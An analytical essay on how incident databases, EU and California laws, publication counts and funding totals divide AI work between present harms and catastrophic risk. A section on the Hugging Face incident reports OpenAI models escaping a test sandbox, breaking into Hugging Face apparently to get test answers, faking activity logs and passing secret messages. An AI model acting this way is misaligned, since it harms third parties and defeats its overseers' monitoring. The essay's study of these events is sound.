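There is a reasonable case for leaving discrimination out of the triggers. Whether a model discriminates depends partly on how a bank or an employer uses it, which the developer may not know before release. The law already forbids them to discriminate. A company can also correct a biased model after releasing it, which is not possible with a pathogen.

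The example of hacking weakens this defence, because hacking is also illegal and its harm also depends on who uses the model, yet developers set thresholds for it. NVIDIA's framework suggests that a trigger for discrimination isn't especially difficult to write, so developers seem to leave one out mostly because of their priorities. Someone who classifies evaluations by what they trigger will therefore put much more of this work under catastrophic risk than someone who classifies them by what they test.

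### From an event to a category

Incidents can change how developers interpret their tests. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from very low to low, explaining that recent disclosures about models' behavior during hacking tests had made it less certain.

An incident is counted only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and makes it public. Someone must then enter it in a database and categorize it. Much can be lost in these steps, as two incidents show.

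The first is a health algorithm used in the United States, which Silva and Oduro cite because it referred too few Black patients for extra care. It ranked patients by how much they were likely to cost. Less money had gone to Black patients than to others who were just as ill, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. No patient could have discovered this from her own case, but Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found it in a 2019 study by comparing many patients' scores with their health.

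The other incident is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were in an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was a service that fetches software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

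Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it before anyone knew where it came from. It also reported the attack to the police, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its own part five days later. Without that disclosure, the event could have been recorded as an ordinary cyberattack by unknown criminals.

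Three public collections might take in such events, and they work differently.

- The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone. It covers alleged harms and near misses involving AI, and editors group all the news reports about one event under a single incident.
- The MIT AI Incident Tracker starts from the AI Incident Database's records. It uses a language model to classify them by cause, by the harm done and by area of risk, such as discrimination, privacy and security, or failures of AI systems themselves.
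- The AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) finds events by scanning news articles automatically. The OECD distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could.

The AI Incident Database and the MIT tracker are therefore not independent sources. An event that nobody submits to the database will be missing from both. The OECD monitor can find events that nobody submitted, but not those that journalists never covered. Discrimination that nobody has measured will be missing from all three, and so will an AI system's escape that a company keeps secret. A rise in recorded incidents in either category could mean more harm or just more people looking for it.

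Categories also depend on who assigns them, and when. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A coder would probably classify the incident as a security issue based on the first account, and as an AI system pursuing goals its developers didn't intend based on the second. Only the second category clearly suggests catastrophic risk, though both describe the same event.

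### Two legal definitions

Laws that require companies to report incidents might solve the problem of missing events, but they also define which events count as incidents. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". The Act's current text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes made in July 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 uses "critical safety incident". Its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in ETO's archive of AI laws.

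| | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Harm to people | A death, or serious harm to a person's health | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries; or any death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights |
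| Harm to property | Serious harm | More than $1 billion |
| Discrimination | Breach of a duty that protects fundamental rights | Not included |
| Incidents without such harm | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Deceiving the developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days |

California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Both laws set shorter deadlines for the most urgent cases.

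The European definition covers both agendas, while California's covers only catastrophic risk and a few related events. The difference is likely to be smaller in practice. The AI Act doesn't require a breach of fundamental rights to be large, but according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) counts only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, to avoid too many reports. A single case of discrimination therefore probably wouldn't be reportable, although a single death would be.

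Other exceptions have the opposite effect. Where a company already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that this applies to finance, where discriminatory loan approvals would be a reportable breach. The same limit applies to AI medical devices, because device rules already cover the reporting of injuries. A count of AI Act reports about these devices would therefore include discrimination but hardly any deaths, even if the devices were causing deaths.

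The two laws are also at different stages. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The AI Act's reporting duty formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it covers few systems until the rules on which systems are high-risk apply. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Europe's official reports over the next year will therefore probably be mostly about these models, even though the Act as a whole addresses discrimination extensively.

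Researchers may not be able to read California's incident reports. The state exempts them from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions sent to legislators may leave out what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized annual summary. That could give the total number of incidents, but outside researchers could not reclassify them.

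### Two incidents under five schemes

Applying each scheme's definitions to the health algorithm and the Hugging Face break-in gives the results below. Only California's decision on the break-in is official.

| Scheme | Health algorithm | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Discrimination | Security, or failure of an AI system |
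| OECD monitor | Incident (rights and health) | Incident (property) |
| EU AI Act | Probably a serious incident, if a public health service used it after December 2027 | Doubtful |
| California SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable, according to the state |

The health algorithm was far too small a model for SB 53 to cover, and that law's list of harms doesn't include unequal treatment. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and this one affected people on a large scale. But the company could report the problem only after someone found it by comparing results across groups of patients.

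The break-in is a harder case. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining provision covers deceiving the developer, and it excludes evaluations designed to bring out such behavior.

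KQED reads this as excluding the test OpenAI was running. The text is less clear, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. In late August, an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the models had faked parts of their activity logs and left each other secret messages. A coder who read it could argue that the models had used deception to escape monitoring, which showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's decision might still be right, but Snow made it before this evidence, which makes the case difficult, was available.

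Before passing SB 53, California legislators amended it so that some kinds of incident count only if they result in harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. Without that amendment, the escape might have counted as a loss of control even though nobody was hurt. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

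Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that the reporting duty for general-purpose models also depends on market access. This is a difficulty because the model chiefly responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI had never released. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that limit may not help because OpenAI hadn't planned to test anything on Hugging Face's servers.

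OpenAI did file a European report about a different incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered the incident, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office. California's law didn't cover that incident either, so the same event can raise Europe's count of reported incidents without raising California's.

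### Regulators, standards and whistleblowers

Governance capacity is even harder to assign, because much of it exists before anybody knows what it will be used for. Under the AI Act, an equality body that suspects discrimination but can't establish it from a company's documents can ask the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks AI products) to organise technical tests. The authority's engineers then work on a present harm, whatever the authority hired them for. The July 2026 changes also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems whose developer made the underlying model. If a company builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office will supervise the tool for discrimination and the model for catastrophic risks.

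Audit standards can also apply to both present harms and catastrophic risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing international standards for managing AI risks mostly address narrow systems and predate today's general-purpose models. It mentions biased outputs and cyberattacks together as risks that need managing. In any audit, somebody has to decide at the start which effects to consider and how much risk is acceptable. An auditor could then follow the same steps to check a credit-scoring system for unfair rejections or a chatbot for help with weapons.

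A whistleblower channel needs a secure way to submit reports, someone to read them and protection against being fired, whatever the complaint is about.

Critics can accept all this and still question who sets the priorities. Silva and Oduro object that developers, government institutes and research nonprofits decide which risks get benchmarks and which failures require action. They argue that companies design their frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. These frameworks influence which evaluations people build, and the evaluations in turn influence which research gets funded and published. A regulator that recruits people trained on those evaluations will have many staff who can test for hacking but few who know how a benefits office treats its claimants.

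The details of the standards and channels partly support this objection. Ziosi and colleagues aimed to study procedures without choosing a set of risks in advance. For the content of safety work, however, they prioritize a standard suited to settings where the main objective is protecting life and physical integrity. An auditor trained on that standard might overlook someone who unfairly loses a job, because that harm isn't physical.

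SB 53's whistleblower protections more clearly favour the catastrophic-risk agenda. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the protections cover only specific catastrophic risks above the threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. An employee who finds that a model ranks women's job applications lower would have to rely on other laws. SB 53 also does not protect outside organisations that evaluate models, whichever harm they find.

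The best reply is that these are features of the rules, which legislators can change without retraining everybody. California could add discrimination to its list of protected disclosures and use the same office and reporting form. In Europe, any authority that receives a report of a rights breach must already inform the bodies that protect those rights. Those bodies would be worse off if Europe had no engineers who could test a model, and weakening the technical staff would not draw more attention to discrimination.

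This reply is right about what the staff could do but doesn't show what they will do. The Next Web reported in the summer of 2026 that the European unit responsible for enforcing the rules on the most powerful models had 36 people. A unit that small has to choose its cases, and in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in it would have struggled to prioritize anything else. Equality bodies can request tests but depend on another authority to run them within "a reasonable time". Whether a technically trained regulator serves both agendas depends on its mandate, its caseload and who manages it.

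According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits, but only from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow. That industry would also have been useful for checking recruitment software. But its first customers would have been paying for audits of catastrophic risk, and firms tend to hire for the work their customers want.

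### What records can divide

Accountants have a distinction that helps here. A separable cost is one that would disappear if an organisation gave up one of its purposes. A joint cost is one that would remain if it gave up either purpose and kept the other. If C is the cost of serving the purposes in brackets:

separable cost of present-harm work = C(both) − C(catastrophic-risk only)

separable cost of catastrophic-risk work = C(both) − C(present-harm only)

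joint cost = C(both) − the two separable costs

An evaluation team might spend €1 million a year, with €600,000 going to test software, access to models and the people who maintain them, €100,000 to bias tests, and €300,000 to tests of whether models help with biological weapons. The separable cost of each set of tests is what the team would save by dropping it, which is €100,000 for the bias tests and €300,000 for the weapons tests. The remaining €600,000 is the joint cost, which the team would still spend if it dropped either set.

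Good accounts can establish all three figures, but they can't show how much of the €600,000 is for present harms, because the team would need the whole sum for either purpose alone. Present-harm work received between €100,000 and €700,000, depending on how much of the €600,000 is credited to it. A percentage split would produce a single figure, but by convention rather than measurement.

For real evaluations, separable costs include the experts who write each test's questions, computing time and any specialist contractors. Records of test items are a start for estimating these costs, but the number of items is a poor guide because BBQ is a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, while a hacking test may involve an agent working for hours on real software. The test software, the access agreement with the developer and general measurement methods are joint costs. Some tests, such as those for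 hacking, are also joint costs because a single result bears on both present crime and catastrophic attacks.

An incident database could record how long editors spend on each category of incident. The reporting form, the website and the work of matching duplicate reports are shared across categories, since the database would need them even if it collected only one kind of incident. The work of investigating an event like the Hugging Face break-in is also shared. A company suffered a real intrusion, and the investigation taught researchers something about how developers can lose control of their models, so an editor could put the incident in two categories after investigating it once.

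Regulators can divide the time their staff spend on particular cases between the two agendas. The AI Office may have to do so, because the amended AI Act lets it reclaim the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff and technical resources, from a company that doesn't comply. Recruitment, training, secure computers and the legal power to demand documents are joint costs, which are harder to divide. If an engineer learns to test models while investigating a discriminatory hiring tool and later uses the same skills on a model that can hack, the regulator can use her time sheets to assign her hours to each case, but not to work out how much of her training to assign to each.

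## How publication counts sort papers

Papers don't record how much time went to each agenda. Researchers measuring how much work serves each one usually have a title, an abstract and a conference name for each paper, and too many papers to read in full, so they work in stages. They choose where to look for papers, screen out those on other subjects, write a codebook, assign each remaining paper to a class, and check a sample of the labels. Each stage affects how much dual-purpose work is counted on each side and how much is left out altogether.

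Two recent counts are easy to compare because they cover many of the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers to study who writes with whom across the two research communities. Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. Both pairs published totals that people can use to measure which agenda has more resources, though neither set out to measure that.

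### Choosing where to look

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four are on machine learning, five on natural language processing, and three on AI ethics or secure and trustworthy AI. They left out preprints, partly because they aren't peer-reviewed and partly because many later become conference papers and would be counted twice. This makes sense for a study of co-authors, but it probably lowers the safety total more than the ethics total because safety researchers rely heavily on preprints.

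Silva and Oduro used ten conferences, nine of which are also on Roytburg and Miller's list, and ended up with 69,290 papers. Their collection is smaller mainly because they took only main-track papers, which excluded workshops and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Many evaluations are benchmarks, so this exclusion removed some dual-purpose work before anyone applied a definition of safety or ethics.

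Including small specialist conferences can substantially change how safety and ethics compare in publication counts. Three ethics conferences supplied only 2.5% of the papers Silva and Oduro examined, but about a third of those they classed as ethics. In 2025, safety narrowly led ethics across all ten conferences, by 1,282 papers to 1,213, but its lead was much larger at the seven general ones, at 1,255 to 836.

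A count can also start from organisations. The *TAI safety bibliographic database* (TAI is "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society profoundly) lists papers that safety organisations reported producing, plus others found in the references of review articles. One of its compilers later called papers by Dan Hendrycks "very borderline", because such research would still happen if nobody were motivated by the safety of transformative AI. Dual-purpose work would struggle to pass this test, because a method that helps hospitals or banks today would usually find a sponsor anyway, however useful it was against catastrophic risks.

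### Screening by keywords

To find relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller took 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields. They found about 11,800 papers with at least one keyword from either list in the title or abstract. The lists they printed have only about 80 terms each, so nobody could repeat the search exactly from the paper alone.

The keywords were tested on 225 hand-labelled papers, a third of them on safety, a third on ethics and a third on neither. The safety keywords found 90.67% of the safety papers, and the ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers. These rates are probably a little high, since the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The safety keywords also matched 41.3% of the papers that weren't about safety, and the ethics keywords matched 56% of those that weren't about ethics. The safety keywords matched so many other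 papers because they included "testing" and "validation", which almost any machine learning paper could contain.

Roytburg and Miller therefore added a second filter. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check from each title and abstract whether the paper's main contribution was to AI safety or AI ethics, which left 6,442 papers. The model discarded about two thirds of the keyword matches from natural language processing, but only 11 of 613 from ICLR, a machine learning conference. They instructed it to reject papers that merely applied AI to another field, and datasets and surveys that contributed nothing new to ethics or safety. The rule on datasets and surveys could remove evaluations, much as Silva and Oduro's choice of tracks did.

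Two people then made their own judgments on a sample of 120 of the model's decisions. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.925) and with the model about as well (0.91 and 0.94). But the decisions were about whether a paper belonged in the collection, so high agreement doesn't show that the papers were put on the right sides.

### From vocabulary to a side

The label came from a score that Roytburg and Miller calculated for each paper:

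score = safety keyword matches / (safety keyword matches + ethics keyword matches)

A paper that scores 1 is "pure safety", one that scores 0 is "pure ethics", and one that scores anything in between is "mixed". The language model also assigned each paper a category, but the score depends only on keywords.

How a dual-purpose paper is classified depends heavily on which of several near-synonyms the researcher prefers. "Interpretability", "explainability" and "testing" are safety keywords, while "transparency", "algorithmic audit" and "AI governance" are ethics keywords. Here is how three hypothetical papers would be classified if they passed the second filter and each keyword counted once.

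| Subject of the paper | Keywords in the abstract | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining loan rejections to applicants | "interpretability", "explainability" | 2/2 = 1 | Pure safety |
| The same research, described slightly differently | "interpretability", "explainability", "transparency" | 2/3 = 0.67 | Mixed |
| Stopping AI systems from helping people make pathogens | "AI governance", "AI regulation" | 0/2 = 0 | Pure ethics |

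The first paper is about a present harm and the third is about a catastrophic risk, so anyone who used the labels to sort papers by agenda would put both in the wrong one. Some terms also overlap. The safety list includes "AI transparency" and the ethics list includes "transparency", so a simple text search would match the phrase "AI transparency" to both lists.

The final totals were close:

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
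|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) | 6,442 |
| Authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) | 20,690 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) | 4,564 |

Ethics has slightly more papers than safety, but safety has many more authors. About half of the people who had written at least two of the papers were mixed, because an author's score combines all of their papers and a single keyword from the other list is enough to move it off 0 or 1.

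The 609 mixed papers use the vocabulary of both fields, which doesn't necessarily make them dual-purpose. An ethics article attacking the idea of existential risk would probably count as mixed, though it might be no use against any catastrophe. A paper on a new defence against hostile inputs would usually count as pure safety, since such papers seldom mention ethics.

### Four classes instead of two

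Silva and Oduro replaced keywords with definitions and had a language model assign each paper to exactly one of four classes. Ethics covers harms that AI systems cause to people and groups. Safety covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A third class, which this section calls reliability, covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation in narrow or deployed models. The fourth, general machine learning, covers everything else.

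They chose a narrow definition of safety because it resembles the one in developers' frontier safety frameworks. They made reliability a separate class because both fields claim that work, and because they didn't want ordinary reliability improvements to count as safety. This partly addresses the problem Ren and colleagues found, that supposed safety results mostly reflected general capability. But it also leaves a lot of dual-purpose work on neither side of the comparison.

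As well as the rules on interpretability, which divide it between safety, ethics and reliability, the codebook has rules for other borderline cases:

- Social bias in language models is ethics, unless a paper studies it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models.
- Methods for protecting privacy while training a model are ethics, but attacks that extract private data from a large language model are safety.
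- Defences against hostile inputs are safety if they protect large language models or AI agents, and reliability if they protect narrow vision systems.

The privacy rule can put papers from a single project in different categories. If a team publishes one paper on getting a language model to reveal patients' records and another on training models that don't leak them, one counts as safety and the other as ethics. The robustness rule sorts papers more by technology than by harm. Research on stickers that fool a car's vision system counts as reliability, even if a failure would cause a fatal crash, while research on getting a chatbot to swear would probably count as safety.

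Classification took two rounds. In the first, a DeepSeek model read all 69,290 titles and abstracts, with instructions to keep a paper when in doubt. It kept 8,374 and labelled 5,202 of them as ethics and 3,172 as safety. In the second, a newer version of the model judged whether ethics or safety was the paper's main goal, a goal equal to others or a side note. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where it was a side note, a step they call the "motivation gate". The newer model could record that it disagreed with a paper's label, but the label didn't change.

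The gate removed 19% of the ethics papers and 31% of the safety papers, leaving 4,226 and 2,182. A robustness paper that mentions dangerous AI only in its last sentence would fail the gate, regardless of what its method could be used for. The gate is also the least reliable label in the study, with a kappa of 0.46 between two models. One of the researchers reviewed the 34 papers in the validation sample on which the models disagreed and sided with the main model on 29. This is reassuring, but reviewing only the disagreements can't find papers that both models got wrong.

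Over the whole period, ethics had almost twice as many papers as safety. But safety rose from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics rose from 318 to 1,213. Safety therefore led in 2025 by 69 papers out of 2,495, or less than 3%. The models' decisions about which candidates should pass the gate differed in 15% of cases, so a different model could plausibly have put ethics ahead.

Even under this narrow definition, most safety papers are about methods with uses on both sides. Interpretability accounts for 761 of them, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for 422, and training models to behave as intended for 398, which together make up 72%. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling uncooperative AI, detecting scheming and deception, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. On the ethics side, only 31 papers are mainly about explanations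 for affected people. Interpretability therefore falls almost entirely under safety in this count, largely because of the rule that general insight into models belongs to safety "even on toy models".

A tracker of three leading machine learning conferences, released in 2026, uses almost the same four classes. It covers 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026 and classifies 2,328 (4.2%) as safety. Safety's share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences. Interpretability is again the largest subject, with 657 papers. But the tracker has 298 safety papers on adversarial robustness, more than twice as many as Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences. Some of the difference is due to the tracker's extra years. Some is probably also due to the two codebooks separating safety from reliability differently, since adversarial robustness was the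 tracker's largest safety subject in 2020–2022, before chatbots became the usual target.

The tracker's creators wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models did this poorly and that people sometimes contradicted one another. Their experience shows how hard it is to classify research by its likely effect. The tracker therefore has tens of thousands of labels but none for relevance to existential risk, which is the central issue in the argument about resources.

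### Comparing the labels

Silva and Oduro checked their classes against Roytburg and Miller's using the 4,317 papers they matched by title in both collections. These were 79.3% of Roytburg and Miller's papers from the conferences both collections cover. Each row of the table is one of Roytburg and Miller's categories, and the percentages show the share of it that Silva and Oduro's first round put in each class. Roytburg and Miller count explainability as safety, but Silva and Oduro list it separately here.

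| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two counts largely agree about ethics but hardly agree about safety. Silva and Oduro's model classified only 27.3% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety, and 63.1% as neither safety nor ethics. These percentages were calculated before the motivation gate was applied, so the overlap in the final totals could only be smaller.

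Silva and Oduro attribute the difference mostly to definitions. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes robustness, uncertainty, formal verification and all explainability. It also includes papers that use safety vocabulary in another sense, such as "conservative" reinforcement learning, which means estimating values cautiously from limited data. If this is right, better coders wouldn't make the totals match. Coders within each team agreed well on whether to keep a paper (Silva and Oduro's two models had a kappa of 0.89), but the two teams still counted mostly different papers as safety.

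The explainability row is the best evidence of how dual-purpose work gets classified. Silva and Oduro's model spread those 344 papers over all four classes, and no class got a majority. Agreement between the counts also seems to depend on where a paper was published. The counts agreed on 96.6% of papers at FAccT, one of the two main ethics conferences, but on only 37.3% at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Ethics conferences are small and mostly publish work on recognised ethics topics. Most of the shared methods appear at technical conferences, so the codebook makes the most difference there.

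### When everything is "safety"

Some counts put research on present harms and catastrophic risks in one broad class. ETO's definition of AI safety, based on whether systems do what their designers intended, includes bias, robustness, explainability, alignment, monitoring and testing. Research that builds a specific idea of fairness into a system counts, but an argument about what fairness means doesn't. ETO also leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, and public policy research is unlikely to qualify under its rules.

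The last rule is a bit odd from either side's point of view, because a paper on how to design an AI regulator could help against both kinds of harm. ETO reasons that policy research is about getting other people to make AI safer and doesn't directly concern how to do it. Governance work that changes how people use a system, such as operator training, can count.

To apply the definition, ETO staff first labelled articles by hand. They then wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, and kept the ones that were right at least 74% of the time. They used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on the results. Finally, they ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in ETO's collection. Each step adds some error, and ETO says that its totals are estimates and that its classifier sometimes includes irrelevant articles.

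An older count used "safety" even more broadly. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) treated ethics and policy as branches of AI safety and put fairness and privacy under "technical AI safety". Their search for "AI ethics" included papers that mentioned "existential risk" together with AI, or "superintelligence" together with risk. Anyone who used their ethics total to measure present-harm work would have counted papers about human extinction and missed the papers on biased algorithms.

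"Responsible AI" is another broad label. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, divides it into 14 dimensions in three layers. The first layer covers what systems should achieve, including fairness, privacy and explainability. The second covers how people control risks, through security, safety and robustness. The third covers who takes responsibility, and includes liability and people's right to challenge a decision. Catastrophic risk has no separate dimension. Safety covers risks to people's physical and mental well-being, the environment, political systems and human rights, and the example of robustness is a food chain that forecasts customer demand. A publication count based on this framework would merge the two agendas almost completely. The count could also rise without any new research, because the 2026 edition added dimensions such as environmental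 sustainability.

Totals for different labels also can't safely be added together, because the definitions overlap. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a search for "trustworthy AI" research that found 29,858 articles in 18 groups over five years. ETO's total for "AI safety" over five years was about 30,000. Adding the two would count many articles on robustness and explainability twice.

The table shows where six subjects usually fall in each codebook. "Counted" means a subject is included in a single total that is not divided into sides.

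| Codebook | Interpretability | Robustness | Fairness | Privacy | Evaluations | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety; "transparency" is ethics | Safety | Ethics | Ethics | Safety; audits are ethics | Ethics |
| Silva and Oduro | Safety, ethics or reliability | Safety or reliability | Mostly ethics | Ethics; some attacks are safety | Safety; bias audits are ethics | Either, mostly ethics |
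| Toner and Acharya | Counted | Counted | Not counted | Not counted | Partly counted | Not counted |
| ETO | Counted | Counted | Counted if built into systems | Mostly not counted | Counted | Partly counted |
| Juric and colleagues | Technical safety | Technical safety | Technical safety | Technical safety | Not counted | Policy, as a branch of safety |
| Stanford HAI | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted as validation and auditing | Counted |

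The two codebooks that oppose safety to ethics classify fairness and privacy fairly consistently. They usually count interpretability, robustness and evaluations as safety or leave them out of the comparison, and they usually count governance as ethics. So people who argue that safety research has overtaken ethics research rely partly on methods that could also serve present-harm work, while those who argue the reverse rely partly on governance research that could also help with catastrophic risks. These collections contain much less of that governance research. Silva and Oduro found 183 ethics papers on governance and law, compared with 761 safety papers on interpretability.

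### How 2% became a figure about extreme risk

One of the best-known figures in the argument depends on ETO's broad definition. *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety came out between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of AI research. Its highlights included fast-growing groups of articles on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, as well as on poisoned training data and explainable machine learning. A year later, with data through 2023, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles over six years, still about 2% of the total.

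The stated share is approximate. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, and 30,000 out of 1.2 million is 2.5%. Rounding may explain the difference from the stated share. The difference matters little to someone who only wants to know whether safety is a small part of AI research, but it changes the estimated size of the field by a quarter.

Bengio and colleagues base the 1–3% in their warning on figures from ETO and from Toner and Acharya, but neither source gives that range. Toner and Acharya found 15,197 papers in eight groups that seemed relevant to safety, compared with more than 1.9 million in groups made up mostly of AI research. That is about 0.8%, which they reported as "less than 1 percent". The range is presumably ETO's 2% with a margin on each side, which would be sensible for such an uncertain estimate, but Bengio and colleagues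 don't explain it.

The two sources also measure different things, since Toner and Acharya left out fairness. Their robustness groups contain 6,154 papers, their interpretability groups 5,004 and their reward learning groups 4,039. Robustness and interpretability, which serve both agendas, therefore make up almost three quarters of the total. Most of the robustness papers are about inputs altered to fool a model. Toner and Acharya thought much of the work on reward learning, which means teaching a system what people want, was about making robots respond better to individual users. They called their study "an initial, exploratory look".

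Bengio and colleagues were comparing safety research with research that makes AI more powerful, and a broad definition of safety suits that comparison. But their 1–3% figure appears in a passage about "large-scale risks that we are not on track to handle well", in a paper with "extreme AI risks" in its title, so a reader could easily take it as the share of AI research that is about preventing catastrophe.

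Correcting that mistake would strengthen the claim that hardly anyone works directly on catastrophic risk. In Silva and Oduro's collection, 28 papers (0.04%) are about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. But that percentage understates how much research might help, because it leaves out all work on interpretability and alignment training.

A narrower definition doesn't guarantee a smaller percentage. Silva and Oduro exclude far more than ETO does, but safety papers make up 3.1% of their collection because they looked only at leading conferences and at later years. ETO's total covers all kinds of English-language AI articles, so the percentages have different denominators and can't be compared directly.

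The 2% figure is also getting old, since it rests on articles up to 2023. In the following year, the number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection rose from 160 to 580. ETO's *AI safety* page, which Bengio and colleagues consulted in February 2024, now covers 2019–2024, so a reader who follows their citation will find different data.

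## How funding totals sort grants

The public entry for a grant is often only a sentence or two, which gives a classifier less to go on than a paper's abstract. When Open Philanthropy (2024) announced $1,095,017 for David Bau of Northeastern University, it described the work as research on "interpreting large language models". The only hint of a harm was the name of the focus area, "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". People who add up grants therefore rely on four rough rules, sorting by funder, recipient, programme or stated purpose.

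Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, dominates most of these totals. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, estimates that Open Philanthropy gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as all the other funders listed.

### Who gave the money

The quickest method is to classify each funder once and give all its grants the same label. This often works because foundations choose grants to suit their aims. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) reports that five funders, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, gave $3.7 million to launch the Distributed AI Research Institute. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the institute to study AI's effects on marginalised groups, so the money is clearly for present-harm work.

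The rule fails when a funder has several aims. The OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million in 2026, by the bulletin's estimate, and its "AI resilience" work includes both biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. Funders on the other side can have equally mixed aims. The Chronicle describes much of the philanthropy in this area as "technology for good" or "ethical A.I.", and one of its examples is $40 million from the Patrick McGovern Foundation to help nonprofits use AI and data, rather than to study the harm AI does.

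Even a funder with a fairly clear focus gives some money to other causes. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, made grants of about $19.9 million. By one count, $13.2 million of that went to AI safety. Classifying all of the fund's grants as AI safety would have raised that figure by about half.

That count comes from an overview of AI safety funding that its author last updated in January 2025. The overview defines AI safety as research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and deliberately leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. The author looked for this research mainly among funders linked to effective altruism and at leading AI companies.

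According to the overview, Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety. Müller and Spielkamp use the same figure in their complaint but describe it as money for alignment research. The overview's total is broader, and its examples include $6.9 million in general support for Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI.

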